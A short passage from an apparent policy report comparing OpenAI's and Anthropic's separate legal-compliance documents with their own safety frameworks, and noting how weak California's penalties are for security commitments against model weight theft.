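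Companies have responded with documents separate from their own safety policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), released in May, explains how the company's security practices fit the Californian and European rules. OpenAI still bases its own decisions on its older Preparedness Framework, which may define catastrophic risk differently, according to the newer document. Anthropic also uses separate documents for legal requirements that go beyond its scaling policy. Readers need both kinds of document to distinguish what a company has to do about weight theft from what it hopes to do.

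Both sets of rules give developers much freedom to decide how much security is enough. Because California's fines depend on what a company promised, a precise commitment, such as a published upload limit, creates more legal risk than a vague one. The fines are also small for this industry. The maximum for one violation is about half a percent of what Google reportedly spent on computing power to train Gemini Ultra in 2023.
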